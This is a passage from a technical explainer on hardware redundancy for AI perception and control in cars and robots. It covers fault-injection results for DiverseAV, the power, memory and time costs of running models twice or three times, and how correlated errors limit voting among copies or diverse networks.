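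To simulate a transient fault, the researchers corrupted the result of one randomly chosen instruction in each of 500 runs per scene. To simulate a permanent fault, they corrupted every use of one type of instruction. They tested each of the GPU's 171 instruction types three times per scene. They counted a run as dangerous if it ended in an accident or if the car strayed at least 2 metres from its average path in fault-free runs.

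| GPU fault | Runs | Hang or crash | Accident | Strayed without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |

Faults in the CPU caused many more hangs and crashes but no accidents or large deviations. The software used the CPU mainly to load and set up the network, so this result may not apply to systems that plan their route on the CPU. The computer can detect a hang or crash without comparing commands.

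#### What DiverseAV detected

The table compares DiverseAV with two alternatives on GPU faults. Precision is the share of alarms that concerned a dangerous fault, and recall is the share of dangerous faults that raised an alarm.

| Design | Precision | Recall | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, compared with its own previous command | 0.17 | 0.52 | One set | Single |
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | One set | Double |
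| Two instances given the same frames | 0.18 | 0.84 | Two sets | Double |

The single instance did badly because normal driving also contains sudden changes, which look like errors when there is nothing to compare them with. A second instance that processes nearly the same scene provides that comparison.

Surprisingly, DiverseAV also beat full duplication. The duplicated instances received identical frames, so their normal differences were small and their limits were set tightly. As a result, they raised many alarms over faults that never endangered the car. Looser limits would probably have improved their precision, so part of the gap comes from the choice of limits. The two instances were also only loosely synchronised. Jha and colleagues expect that a pair compared at every instruction would catch every error, but they considered it too expensive to build and too sensitive to harmless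 faults.

DiverseAV raised GPU use from 14 to 15 percent and CPU use from 4 to 5 percent. Main memory use doubled from 431 to 862 megabytes, and graphics memory use doubled from 198 to 396 megabytes. The driving software used unusually little computing power. A production car uses far more of its processors' capacity, so even a small increase could matter.

The study reports a probability of about 0.001 that a fault is missed and leads to a hazard. This figure comes from 4 missed hazards in 3,189 experiments, a total that matches the 3,039 GPU fault runs plus 150 runs without faults. The probability is low mainly because most of the injected faults were harmless. Only 37 runs were dangerous, and DiverseAV missed 4 of them, or about 11 percent, which is roughly in line with the reported recall. This miss rate is a better measure of how well DiverseAV handles a dangerous fault, but it is uncertain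 because there were so few cases.

None of the 150 fault-free runs caused an alarm. Each covered 30 to 60 seconds of driving, so they total at most two and a half hours. That is too little to rule out a false alarm every couple of hours, which would be far too often for a car that has to stop at each one.

### Three conditions for using alternate frames

Consecutive frames must be similar enough for their outputs to be compared, and driving commands meet this condition better than bounding boxes do. If a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide moves 5 pixels sideways between frames, the two boxes overlap with an IoU of only 3/13, or 0.23, and a voter would treat them as different people. A detector checked this way would have to predict where each box should be in the next frame. The comparator must also allow for a short disagreement when a person appears in one instance's frame before the other's.

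Each instance must also drive safely with half the images. Jha and colleagues cite earlier research in which a commercial driving system's cameras could safely run at 10 frames per second instead of 30 in many scenarios. In their fault-free tests, DiverseAV stayed within 50 centimetres of the original system's path and had no collisions. The safety margin may be smaller for software that combines several images. A tracker that must detect a pedestrian in three frames before confirming the detection needs about 100 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, but about 200 if it receives every other frame. Designers can send some frames to both instances, but this requires more computation.

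DiverseAV does not determine which instance is wrong or whether the fault is permanent. The study assumes that a backup can take over after an alarm and bring the car to a safe state. Alarms came well over a second before the collision, compared with a braking reaction time of about 0.85 seconds for automated vehicles. But a permanent GPU defect may also cause a backup on the same GPU to fail, so the backup needs other hardware, which reduces the saving from running both instances on one computer.

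The experiments also left out faults in main memory and caches, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect them. Each instance has its own memory, so a flipped weight should normally affect only one instance and show up in the comparison, but the study did not test this. The comparison also misses errors made by the model itself, because both instances use the same trained network.

### Repeating work in language models and robots

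In recent research on language models, systems often repeat only part of the computation, or repeat it only after a warning sign. Much of this research concerns training, where a silent error can enter the weights and affect all later learning. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) cite reports that such errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about once every one or two weeks. They injected faults into GPU matrix multiplications while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When a weight update looked suspicious, the system repeated the latest training step, which largely removed the damage. They did not inject the fault again during the repeat, so the experiment shows recovery only from a fault that has passed. A defect that recurred each time could corrupt the repeat too.

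*TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes one part of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly a language model relates each word to the others. If the results differ, or if another check finds an unusual jump in the model's internal values, the system repeats the training step before it changes any weights. Across two small models, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It detected every error injected into the part it recomputed, but only 71 percent of all injected errors in one model and 63 percent in the other. Most of the errors it missed were in parts it did not recompute. It caught just over 40 percent of errors that affected only 10 numbers.

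Training can pause to repeat a step, but a model that controls a vehicle must produce its output by a deadline. *ReaLM* (2025), which protects language models in use, covers only transient errors in computation and assumes that error-correcting codes correct memory errors. It excludes permanent faults on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect. The defects in the Google servers are evidence that permanent faults can be hard to detect, since they had escaped the manufacturers' tests and often appeared only in particular sequences of instructions.

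In robotics, *CREATE* (2026) protects a planner and a controller by checking for abnormal values during a single run. This avoids the delay of a second run but can miss an error that stays within the normal range. A second run can catch such an error if the fault does not produce the same error again.

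## What does replication cost, and when is it better to pay in hardware or in time?

A second copy of the pedestrian detector requires more money and power if it has its own chip, and more time if it runs after the first on the same chip. Replication also adds several less obvious overheads, not all of which double. The table lists them for two identical copies. Those that double would triple with three full copies.

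| Cost | Second copy on a separate chip | Second run on the same chip |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Doubles | Doubles |
| Memory for weights | Doubles | Unchanged, unless the system keeps a spare set |
| Memory traffic | Doubles in total, unchanged for each chip | Doubles, unless both runs share the loaded weights |
| Energy per image | About doubles | About doubles |
| Peak power | Doubles | About the same |
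| Heat to remove | About doubles | Rises, because the chip rests less |
| Response time | Almost unchanged | About doubles |
| Chip area | Doubles | Almost unchanged |
| Developing and testing the model | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row changes if the copies are dissimilar. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for a different type of model, different training data and a different development team for each copy. The second model then costs at least as much to develop and test as the first, and engineers have to repeat the work for both whenever the cameras change.

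### Power, memory and chip area

Running two copies roughly doubles energy use, but not exactly, because some parts of a chip use no more energy for two copies than for one, while others perform extra operations. *Safe-NEureka*, the satellite accelerator that can pair its two halves, used 88 to 123 percent more energy in checked mode, depending on the type of layer.

A second computer strains a small robot's power supply more than a car's. The developer kit for DRIVE AGX Thor, a car computer from NVIDIA, has a system power of 350 watts. If an electric car uses 18 kilowatts at motorway speed, a second one adds about 2 percent to the car's power use. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*, a related module for robots costs $2,999 and draws between 40 and 130 watts. A robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run one of these modules at full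 power for less than eight hours, or two for less than four, even if its motors used no power.

The computer turns this power into heat. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a robotaxi computer that connects to the vehicle's liquid cooling system. A satellite has no surrounding air and must radiate its heat into space, so cooling can rule out a second chip even when the solar panels could power it.

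Storage is less of a problem. A network with 2.7 billion weights of two bytes each needs 5.4 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's car computer has 64 gigabytes of memory. But that memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes about 20 milliseconds, and reading them again takes another 20.

Chip area can more than triple in a triplex if engineers triplicate very small units. Flad and colleagues report that in some designs for FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, triplicating every logic gate and adding voters multiplied the logic used by 4.5 to 7.5 and halved the speed. One tool that keeps the copies' wiring physically apart made circuits 22 percent slower on average than ordinary triplication. Designers can save area and power by triplicating only the most significant bits. In an image-processing circuit, this took 19.5 percent less area and 24.7 percent less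 power than full triplication, but with small errors in the image.

### Why a control routine is easy to repeat and a large network is not

Many of the programs that engineers have traditionally run two or three times are tiny. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, describes a classic controller that measures how far a machine is from its target. It multiplies the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change each by a fixed number, then adds the results. A modern processor can do this in well under a microsecond, so even the machine monitor that Doran and Reif describe, which has 10 microseconds to reach its safe state, could run such a routine three times.

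A large network takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds per run. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the speed of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They started from π0, a real model with 2.7 billion weights, and designed larger versions of it. The table gives their speeds for Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, and divides them by two and three to show the speed when each computation is run two or three times.

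| Weights in the model | Single runs per second | Runs per second if each is doubled | Runs per second if each is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Jiang and colleagues regard 10 runs per second as acceptable for real-time control, so even the smallest model falls just short when it runs twice. Their figures are also theoretical limits. On another GPU, carefully tuned software reached 73 to 83 percent of the calculated speed. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 127 milliseconds per run on Jetson Thor for π0.5, a later model in the same series. Two runs would take about a quarter of a second, while some robots' motors can accept a new command every millisecond.

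Models for space can be even slower. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that its docking model would need at least 340 milliseconds per run on similar hardware at 130 watts. Each run would use up to 44 joules. Running the model twice to check the result would take at least 680 milliseconds and use up to 88 joules. A rover moving slowly towards its dock may be able to wait that long, but a robot arm catching a falling object cannot.

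Moving to a larger model can add more running time than replication does. In the table, three runs of the 2.7-billion-weight model take less time than one run of the 9.1-billion-weight model. A developer with enough computing power for the larger model could therefore run the smaller one three times and vote on the outputs. Larger models tend to be more accurate, as Jiang and colleagues note, so the developer must choose between fewer model errors and better protection against hardware faults.

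Faster computers have not settled this choice, because developers also want larger models. Waymo has increased its onboard computing power twentyfold in eight years, and its custom sensor-processing chips alone deliver more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. The computer has two engines that normally work as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. To the extent that the engines divide the work, both are useful on every trip, but neither checks the other's results. NVIDIA's *In Vehicle Computing* describes a driverless-car platform with two Thor chips on one board, and likewise cites performance and redundancy as reasons for having two.

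### Why a second computation can take less than twice as long

The chip calculates and fetches data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long one run takes. If fetching is slower, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time, and a second computation can use them then.

Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, describe how to tell which one sets the pace. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Arithmetic is the bottleneck if

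operations / bytes moved > operations per second / bytes per second.

The left side is the program's arithmetic intensity, and the right side depends only on the chip. Kosaian and Rashmi used an NVIDIA T4 GPU, which can perform 65 trillion operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, a ratio of 203 operations per byte. Below an intensity of 203, memory is the bottleneck.

A network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take up 2 million bytes at two bytes each. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs 2 million operations, or one per byte. On the T4, fetching the weights takes 6.25 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03. Running the layer a second time doubles the time to 12.5 microseconds if the chip fetches the weights again, but adds at most 0.03 microseconds if it uses each weight twice per fetch.

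Repeating the computation can add much more time in other layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights all over the image, so it does far more arithmetic with each byte. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, Kosaian and Rashmi found arithmetic intensities from 1 to 511 in different layers when the input was a high-definition image. A second computation adds almost no time in some of these layers and nearly as much time as the first in others. Larger images raise the intensity, so repetition adds more time in a pedestrian detector that needs high resolution to find distant people.

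The gap between arithmetic and memory speed has grown. The T4 calculates 5.9 times as fast as its predecessor but moves data only 1.7 times as fast. Processing many images together would keep the arithmetic units busier, but a car has to react to each image as it arrives. Waymo reports that its computers often process only a few inputs at a time.

#### How large is the saving in practice?

Producing several outputs from shared weights can take little extra time. Lee and colleagues measured this on robot models that first interpret the image and the instruction, then use a smaller network, the action expert, to produce the movements. They had the action expert produce several sets of movements at once from the same interpretation. On Jetson Thor, producing five sets took 7 to 18 percent longer than producing one, depending on the model, and producing 20 sets took 45 to 110 percent longer.

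The five sets were not redundant copies, because they started from different random numbers so that the best could be chosen. The interpretation also ran only once, so an error there would affect all five. A duplex would have to give both computations the same random numbers and run the interpretation twice. Interpretation usually has a higher arithmetic intensity, so repeating it would add more time.

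Estimates differ on how much of a robot model is limited by memory speed. Jiang and colleagues calculated that it limits every part of π0 on Jetson Thor, whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured performance on a Jetson computer and found that memory speed limits action generation, but inefficient software limits the processing of camera images and the main processor limits input preparation. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) measured an RTX 4090, a fast desktop GPU, and found that memory was the bottleneck for 62 percent of GPU time in one robot model and 58 percent in another. If a second computation added no time to 60 percent of a run and doubled the rest, the run would take 1.4 times as long instead of twice as long.

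Even that estimate is optimistic, because a second computation needs more than arithmetic units. Kosaian and Rashmi tried replicating multiplications inside each GPU thread, the smallest unit of work, so that both copies shared the loaded data. Storing a second set of results took up so many registers, the chip's fastest storage, that the GPU could run fewer threads at once and slowed down significantly. A version that added up the duplicate results in four registers avoided this problem, but it still increased the running time by more than 70 percent for the largest matrices, because both copies had to share the same arithmetic units.

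Two computations that share weights also share any corruption in them. Fetching the weights again between the computations could expose the corruption, but would use up the time that sharing saves. Kosaian and Rashmi assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so a designer who copies their approach needs such codes or a separate check on the weights.

Designers can also save time by repeating only the parts of a program in which errors matter. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Software Resilience in GPGPU Applications via Partial Thread Protection*, injected simulated faults into GPU programs to find threads whose errors rarely changed the final output. They then separated these threads from the others and replicated only the others. This took 20.6 percent fewer clock cycles on average than duplicating everything, and 27.2 percent fewer than triplicating everything.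 But they could count a thread as reliable even if up to 5 percent of its faults silently corrupted the output, which may be too many for a braking function. The results also apply to a particular input, while each image from a car's cameras is a new input.

Even so, two copies can take more than twice as long to run as one if they overflow the cache or if the comparison is slow, as the earlier GPU experiments showed.

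### Eight ways to run the same detector

Suppose the pedestrian detector takes 20 milliseconds per image on a chip that draws 60 watts while running, and a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. One run uses 60 × 0.020 = 1.2 joules. The table excludes the time spent comparing results and the power a chip draws while waiting.

| Design | Response time | Images per second | Energy per image | Hardware and peak power |
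|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 20 ms | 30 | 1.2 J | One chip, 60 W |
| Spatial duplex | 20 ms | 30 | 2.4 J | Two chips, 120 W |
| Temporal duplex | At least 40 ms | At most 25 | 2.4 J | One chip, 60 W |
| Temporal duplex with shared weights | 28 ms | 30 | 1.7 J or more | One chip, 60 W or more |
| Spatial triplex | 20 ms | 30 | 3.6 J | Three chips, 180 W |
| Third run on demand, one chip | At least 40 ms, or 60 ms after a mismatch | At most 25 | 2.4 J, or 3.6 J after a mismatch | One chip, 60 W |
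| Third run on demand, two chips | 20 ms, or 40 ms after a mismatch | 30, with a delay after a mismatch | 2.4 J, or 3.6 J after a mismatch | Two chips, 120 W |
| Alternate frames | 20 ms | 30, of which each instance handles 15 | 1.2 J | One chip, 60 W, two sets of weights |

The temporal duplex misses the frame deadline by 7 milliseconds. If it processed every image, the delay would accumulate, growing by 100 milliseconds after 15 images, so the system has to skip some. If it always takes the newest image, it processes five out of every six, and the response time varies between 40 and 67 milliseconds. Setting the camera to 25 images per second gives a steady response time of 40 milliseconds but leaves no time for the comparison, so 20 images per second would be more realistic.

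Missing the frame deadline is not necessarily dangerous, because the fault-tolerant time interval may be much longer. Qutub and colleagues, for example, used half a second in their experiments. A car at 130 km/h travels 0.7 metres in the extra 20 milliseconds, which may be acceptable if the rest of the system, from the tracker to the brakes, was designed for the slower rate.

Spatial and temporal duplexes both double the energy per image because they do the work twice, but they distribute the heat differently. With a single run per image, the chip is idle for 13 of every 33 milliseconds and averages 36 watts. A temporal duplex at 25 images per second runs the chip continuously at 60 watts, so it may need better cooling even though its peak power is unchanged. A spatial duplex at 30 images per second averages 72 watts in total across its two chips.

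Chips also draw power while idle. If they draw 15 watts, the single run uses 1.4 joules per image and the spatial duplex uses 2.8. The temporal duplex at 25 images per second still uses 2.4 because its chip is never idle. Temporal redundancy can use somewhat less energy per image than spatial redundancy, but it also processes fewer images per second.

The shared-weight design takes 28 milliseconds if memory is the bottleneck for 12 of the run's 20 milliseconds and only the other 8 double. A detector made up mostly of convolutions could take much closer to 40. The shared-weight design is the only one in the table that compares two computations of every image on one chip within the frame deadline, but it misses corrupted weights and many permanent defects.

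Doing a third run only when the first two disagree adds almost nothing to the average energy if mismatches are rare, but the system has to be able to wait for the result. The result takes 60 milliseconds on one chip and 40 on two, so it comes 27 or 7 milliseconds after the next image has arrived.

Having two instances process alternate frames, as DiverseAV does, appears to add no overhead except memory, but it delays error detection. The first instance's result is ready after 20 milliseconds and already controls the car before the second instance's result, from the next image, is ready at 53 milliseconds.

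### Is it better to run a smaller model twice?

A designer who cannot add a chip could replace the detector with one that takes 15 milliseconds. Two runs would take 30 milliseconds and leave 3 for the comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues, running time grows roughly in proportion to network size, so the new network would have about a quarter fewer weights. Two runs would use 1.8 joules, compared with 2.4 for two runs of the larger network.

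But a smaller network usually makes more mistakes, and running it twice does not correct them. The change makes the car safer only if the second run prevents more dangerous errors than the smaller model adds:

d × h > m_small − m_large,

where h is the rate of dangerous hardware errors, d is the share of them that the second run catches, and the two values of m are the rates at which the models themselves make dangerous mistakes.

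Suppose a car runs a smaller model twice instead of a larger model once. If dangerous hardware errors occur once in a million hours and the second run catches three quarters of them, roughly the share that Wan and colleagues measured for re-execution, it prevents 0.75 errors in that time. If the larger model makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million hours, the smaller one can make at most 10.75 without making the car less safe overall. A smaller model that makes 10 percent more mistakes than the larger one would make 11, so the duplex would reduce safety.

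These rates are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how common model errors are relative to hardware errors. If model errors are much more common, as they probably are for a pedestrian detector on an ordinary road, even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a second run. On a satellite with frequent bit flips and a simple task, the smaller model may be the better choice. The formula also assumes that the car can stop safely whenever the comparison finds an error.

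Another option is to keep the larger model, run it twice and accept a lower frame rate. Xu and colleagues offer a way to compare such choices. They describe timing rules under which at least *m* of every *k* consecutive runs must meet their deadline. One such pattern is to process five of every six images. The designer calculates how far the vehicle could stray from its ideal path under each pattern, then does the same for the errors of a less accurate network, so the effects of late and wrong results can be compared in metres. They also stress that a late result matters much more during a sharp manoeuvre than on a straight road, so an average can hide the most important cases.

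### Choosing between hardware and time

Permanent faults are the strongest reason to add hardware. Repetition in time helps mainly against transient faults. Wilks and colleagues state that it helps only against these, which is slightly too strong. A permanent defect sometimes produces different errors in two runs, but a designer cannot rely on that. If the only chip fails completely, the model cannot run at all, so a system that must keep working after a permanent fault needs other hardware to run on.

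For transient faults, the choice between extra hardware and extra time depends mainly on how much spare time the system has. Flad and colleagues advise designers to begin by asking how much slack their deadline leaves. Some systems have more slack than their frame rate suggests. Many robot models predict a sequence of movements, and the robot carries out several of them before the model runs again. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of runs by 25 to 60 percent by choosing how many movements to carry out each time. A 60 percent reduction would save enough time to run the model twice whenever it is needed. However, with fewer runs, the robot goes longer without observing its surroundings.

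A second copy can run on a nearby server. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a data-centre GPU there could return a result in 8 milliseconds over fast Wi-Fi and 28 over 5G, compared with 53 on Jetson Thor. A warehouse robot could therefore check its own result against the server's without using more battery power for computing. However, exact comparison would probably be impossible because the server has a different GPU. The robot would also lose its protection whenever the connection failed, which makes this a poor basis for safety in a car at motorway speed.

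Mixed designs can use the same hardware in different ways as conditions change. Two chips can check the example detector at the full 30 images per second. If one fails and a self-test identifies which, the other can continue alone and run each image twice, at no more than 25 images per second. This gives the car some protection against transient faults until it reaches a place to stop. Flad and colleagues also describe a scheduler that sets the number of copies of each job so that all of them finish before the deadline, adding copies when the processor has spare capacity and dropping them when it is busy.

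Full spatial triplication is a good choice when a system must correct errors immediately and without interruption. Flad and colleagues go further, calling it non-negotiable where certification matters most, as in aviation. That rule is too broad, because two self-checking pairs, or a main system with a checker and a fallback, can also keep a vehicle under control.

The table lists suggested starting points for the most common combinations. "Runs that fit" is the number of runs one chip can finish before the deadline.

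| Faults to handle | Runs that fit | Power and space | After a fault | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Two | One chip | May stop | Temporal duplex |
| Transient | Three | One chip | Must continue | Temporal, with a third run on demand and reloaded weights |
| Transient, in arithmetic only | Between one and two | One chip | May stop | Temporal duplex with shared weights and protected memory |
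| Transient and permanent | One | Two chips | May stop | Spatial duplex |
| Transient and permanent | Two | Two chips | Must continue, but may slow down | Mixed: spatial duplex, then repeated runs on the healthy chip |
| Transient and permanent | One | Three chips | Must continue at full speed | Spatial triplex |
| Transient and permanent, if a short delay in detection is safe | One | One main chip and a simple backup | Backup brings the vehicle to a stop | Mixed: alternate frames, with the backup on other hardware |
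| Model errors | Any number | Any | Either | No number of identical copies is enough |

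## What if all the copies make the same mistake?

A voter cannot correct a model error that all the copies share, such as failing to detect the person in a wheelchair. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the copies differ. How much that helps depends on how many failures the copies still have in common, and even a small fraction of common failures can cause more system failures than all other causes combined.

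### What a small shared part costs

In the ten-hour drive calculated earlier, each copy failed with a probability q of 10⁻⁴, and a triplex of independent copies lost its majority with a probability of about 3q², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose instead that a fraction β of each copy's failures hits all three copies at once. The triplex then fails with a probability of about

βq + 3(1 − β)²q².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures during the same drive. If β is 10 percent, the first term is 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the figure for independent copies.

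| Share of failures common to all copies (β) | Probability that the triplex fails | Improvement over a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | About 3,300 times |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | About 770 times |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 97 times |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | None |

Shared failures dominate unless β is below about 3q, which is 0.03 percent here. Drago and colleagues assume 12.5 percent, far above this threshold. If β is 10 percent, making each copy ten times less likely to fail improves the triplex only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the copies were independent. Adding a fourth and fifth copy does not reduce the shared term.

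Identical copies of a model make the same errors, so β is 100 percent for those errors, and they can be much more frequent than hardware failures. Delseny and colleagues convert a model's error rate into failures per hour by counting how often it meets an obstacle. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it might meet one every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it might meet one an hour. In the city, it fails 6,000 times as often as the hardware in the ten-hour example, which failed at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Most misses do not end in an accident, but the gap is large enough that hardware failures, which a triplex of identical copies protects against, may still be the smaller problem.

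### Five ways to make copies differ

Delseny and colleagues list five sources of dissimilarity and what each protects against. The last column of the table applies them to the pedestrian detector.

| What differs | Example | Protects against | What the copies can still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each copy learns from its own images | Corrupted or noisy training data | Gaps in both collections, such as too few wheelchairs |
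| Model | A neural network and a decision tree | Weaknesses of one type of model | Gaps in the training data |
| Implementation | Two software frameworks | Faults in one framework | Everything the models have learned |
| Inputs | Two chains of sensors | Local weaknesses of the model | Conditions that impair both sensors, such as heavy rain |
| Hardware | Two types of chip | Hardware failures | All model errors |

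Running the copies on different chips or frameworks doesn't fix errors in the model itself. Giving them different inputs can help even if they use the same network, because a person the network fails to detect from one angle may be easy to detect from another.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend further measures, such as using sensors from different manufacturers and a testing team that is independent of the developers. They also suggest dividing the job by type of situation. In a trial with a small model car, one network classified each image as a straight or a corner, then passed it to a steering network trained for that case. This worked much better than a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong steering network. Only one steering network controls the car at a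 time, so there is no vote to correct the mistake.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter combines the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether such programs fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes it, 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Their programs had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, checking 15 mostly geometric conditions. Each program first had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

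Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of them fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

Adding up the probabilities of each program failing alone gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently, the expected share of inputs with two or more failures would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails. The actual share was significantly higher, so the programs did not fail independently. A few kinds of fault, mostly in the geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

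Bloomfield and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of the problem itself, which leads separate developers to similar mistakes. The effect can be strong even when the developers have nothing else in common. Suppose 1 percent of images are hard, and two detectors each fail on half of those and on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Suppose also that on any given image, one detector's failure makes the other's no more likely. Each detector then fails on 0.6 percent of all images. If failures were independent overall, both would fail on 0.0036 percent of images. In this example both fail on 0.25 percent, about 70 times as many, and nearly all of those are hard images.

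Later researchers disagreed about what to do. As Ron and colleagues recount, Bishop blamed gaps and ambiguities in the specification, which every team inherits. Littlewood and Miller argued that teams could gain more by using different development methods. Hatton also found dependent failures, in a different test, but argued that several versions could still be worth having.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers, so their results are evidence about software rather than the outputs of perception models. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, and this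 mistake appeared in all three languages.

Voting on three programs reduced the average failure rate from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of these contained at least two programs that never failed individually, so the majority was always correct. Only the other 1,548 groups avoided failure because their members failed on different inputs.

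### Two networks reading handwritten digits

In 2020, Doran and Reif ran an early test of the same question for learned models. They paired small networks that read handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks gave it. Some networks were fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and others were convolutional.

Out of 10,000 images, one fully connected network misread 151 and one convolutional network misread 42. Both gave the same wrong digit for 17 images. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on fewer than one image on average, and they would not always have given the same wrong digit.

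The pair still made 60 percent fewer undetected errors than the better network alone. It stopped 25 wrong answers but also held back 127 that the convolutional network had got right. The two networks disagreed on 1.52 percent of the images. At 30 images per second, that would mean a mismatch about every two seconds, and a car could not stop each time. Two different models therefore cannot simply replace the identical copies in a duplex, because the system also needs a way to handle disagreement other than stopping.

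Similar networks shared more of their errors. Two fully connected networks that differed only in the precision of their intermediate results individually misread 160 and 151 images, and they gave the same wrong answer for 112.

Doran and Reif also trained two convolutional networks of the same type on separate halves of the training images and added up their scores for each digit. The combination was right on 99.57 percent of the test images, while one network trained on all the training images reached 99.58 percent. Splitting the data made each network slightly worse, and combining the networks only made up for that loss. An engineer who wants to train each network on different data therefore needs to collect more data.

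### How strongly do network errors correlate?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured the correlation between the errors of two networks. A correlation ρ of 0 means that one network's errors are no more likely when the other is wrong, and a correlation of 1 means that both always fail on the same images. If each network fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of about

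ρp + p².

When p is very small, the first term dominates and ρ plays the same part as β in the earlier table.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied the training data, the network structure and the method of setting the starting weights, one at a time and in combination.

| Training data of the two networks | Correlation on letters | Correlation on photographs |
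|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Different training data clearly reduced the correlation, while different structures and starting weights had almost no effect. However, the structures differed only by an extra convolutional layer in one network, so these results provide little evidence about pairs as unlike as a neural network and a decision tree.

Networks trained on different data each got about 10.4 percent of the letter images wrong. Their errors have a correlation of 0.58, so two networks both fail on about 6.5 percent of the images, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. The second network is right on fewer than four in ten of the images that the first gets wrong.

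The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. The correlation was 0.99 or 1.0 for every pair in the most confident group, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group. Confident errors are rare, and some may be correct answers to images with wrong labels, which would count as errors for both networks. Even so, a second network seems least likely to help when the first is confidently wrong, and the first network's uncertainty would not flag those errors either.

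#### Training networks to disagree

The researchers then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty when one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 percent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent.

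Different inputs had a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues made flat pictures of three-dimensional digits from five angles and gave each of five networks a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty, and adding one did not improve the group's results. But each network was right only 70 to 82 percent of the time, and pictures of digits are a weak substitute for data from a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Those sensors differ physically, so their errors may be less correlated, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

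### How should different models vote?

Models trained separately usually differ in accuracy, so giving each an equal vote may not be the best rule. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compared several voting rules for a system of three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0).

- **Majority voting** accepts a sign if at least two models name it.
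- **Weighted voting** gives the better models more votes.
- **Soft voting** adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each sign and picks the sign with the highest total.
- **Weighted soft voting** multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight before adding them.

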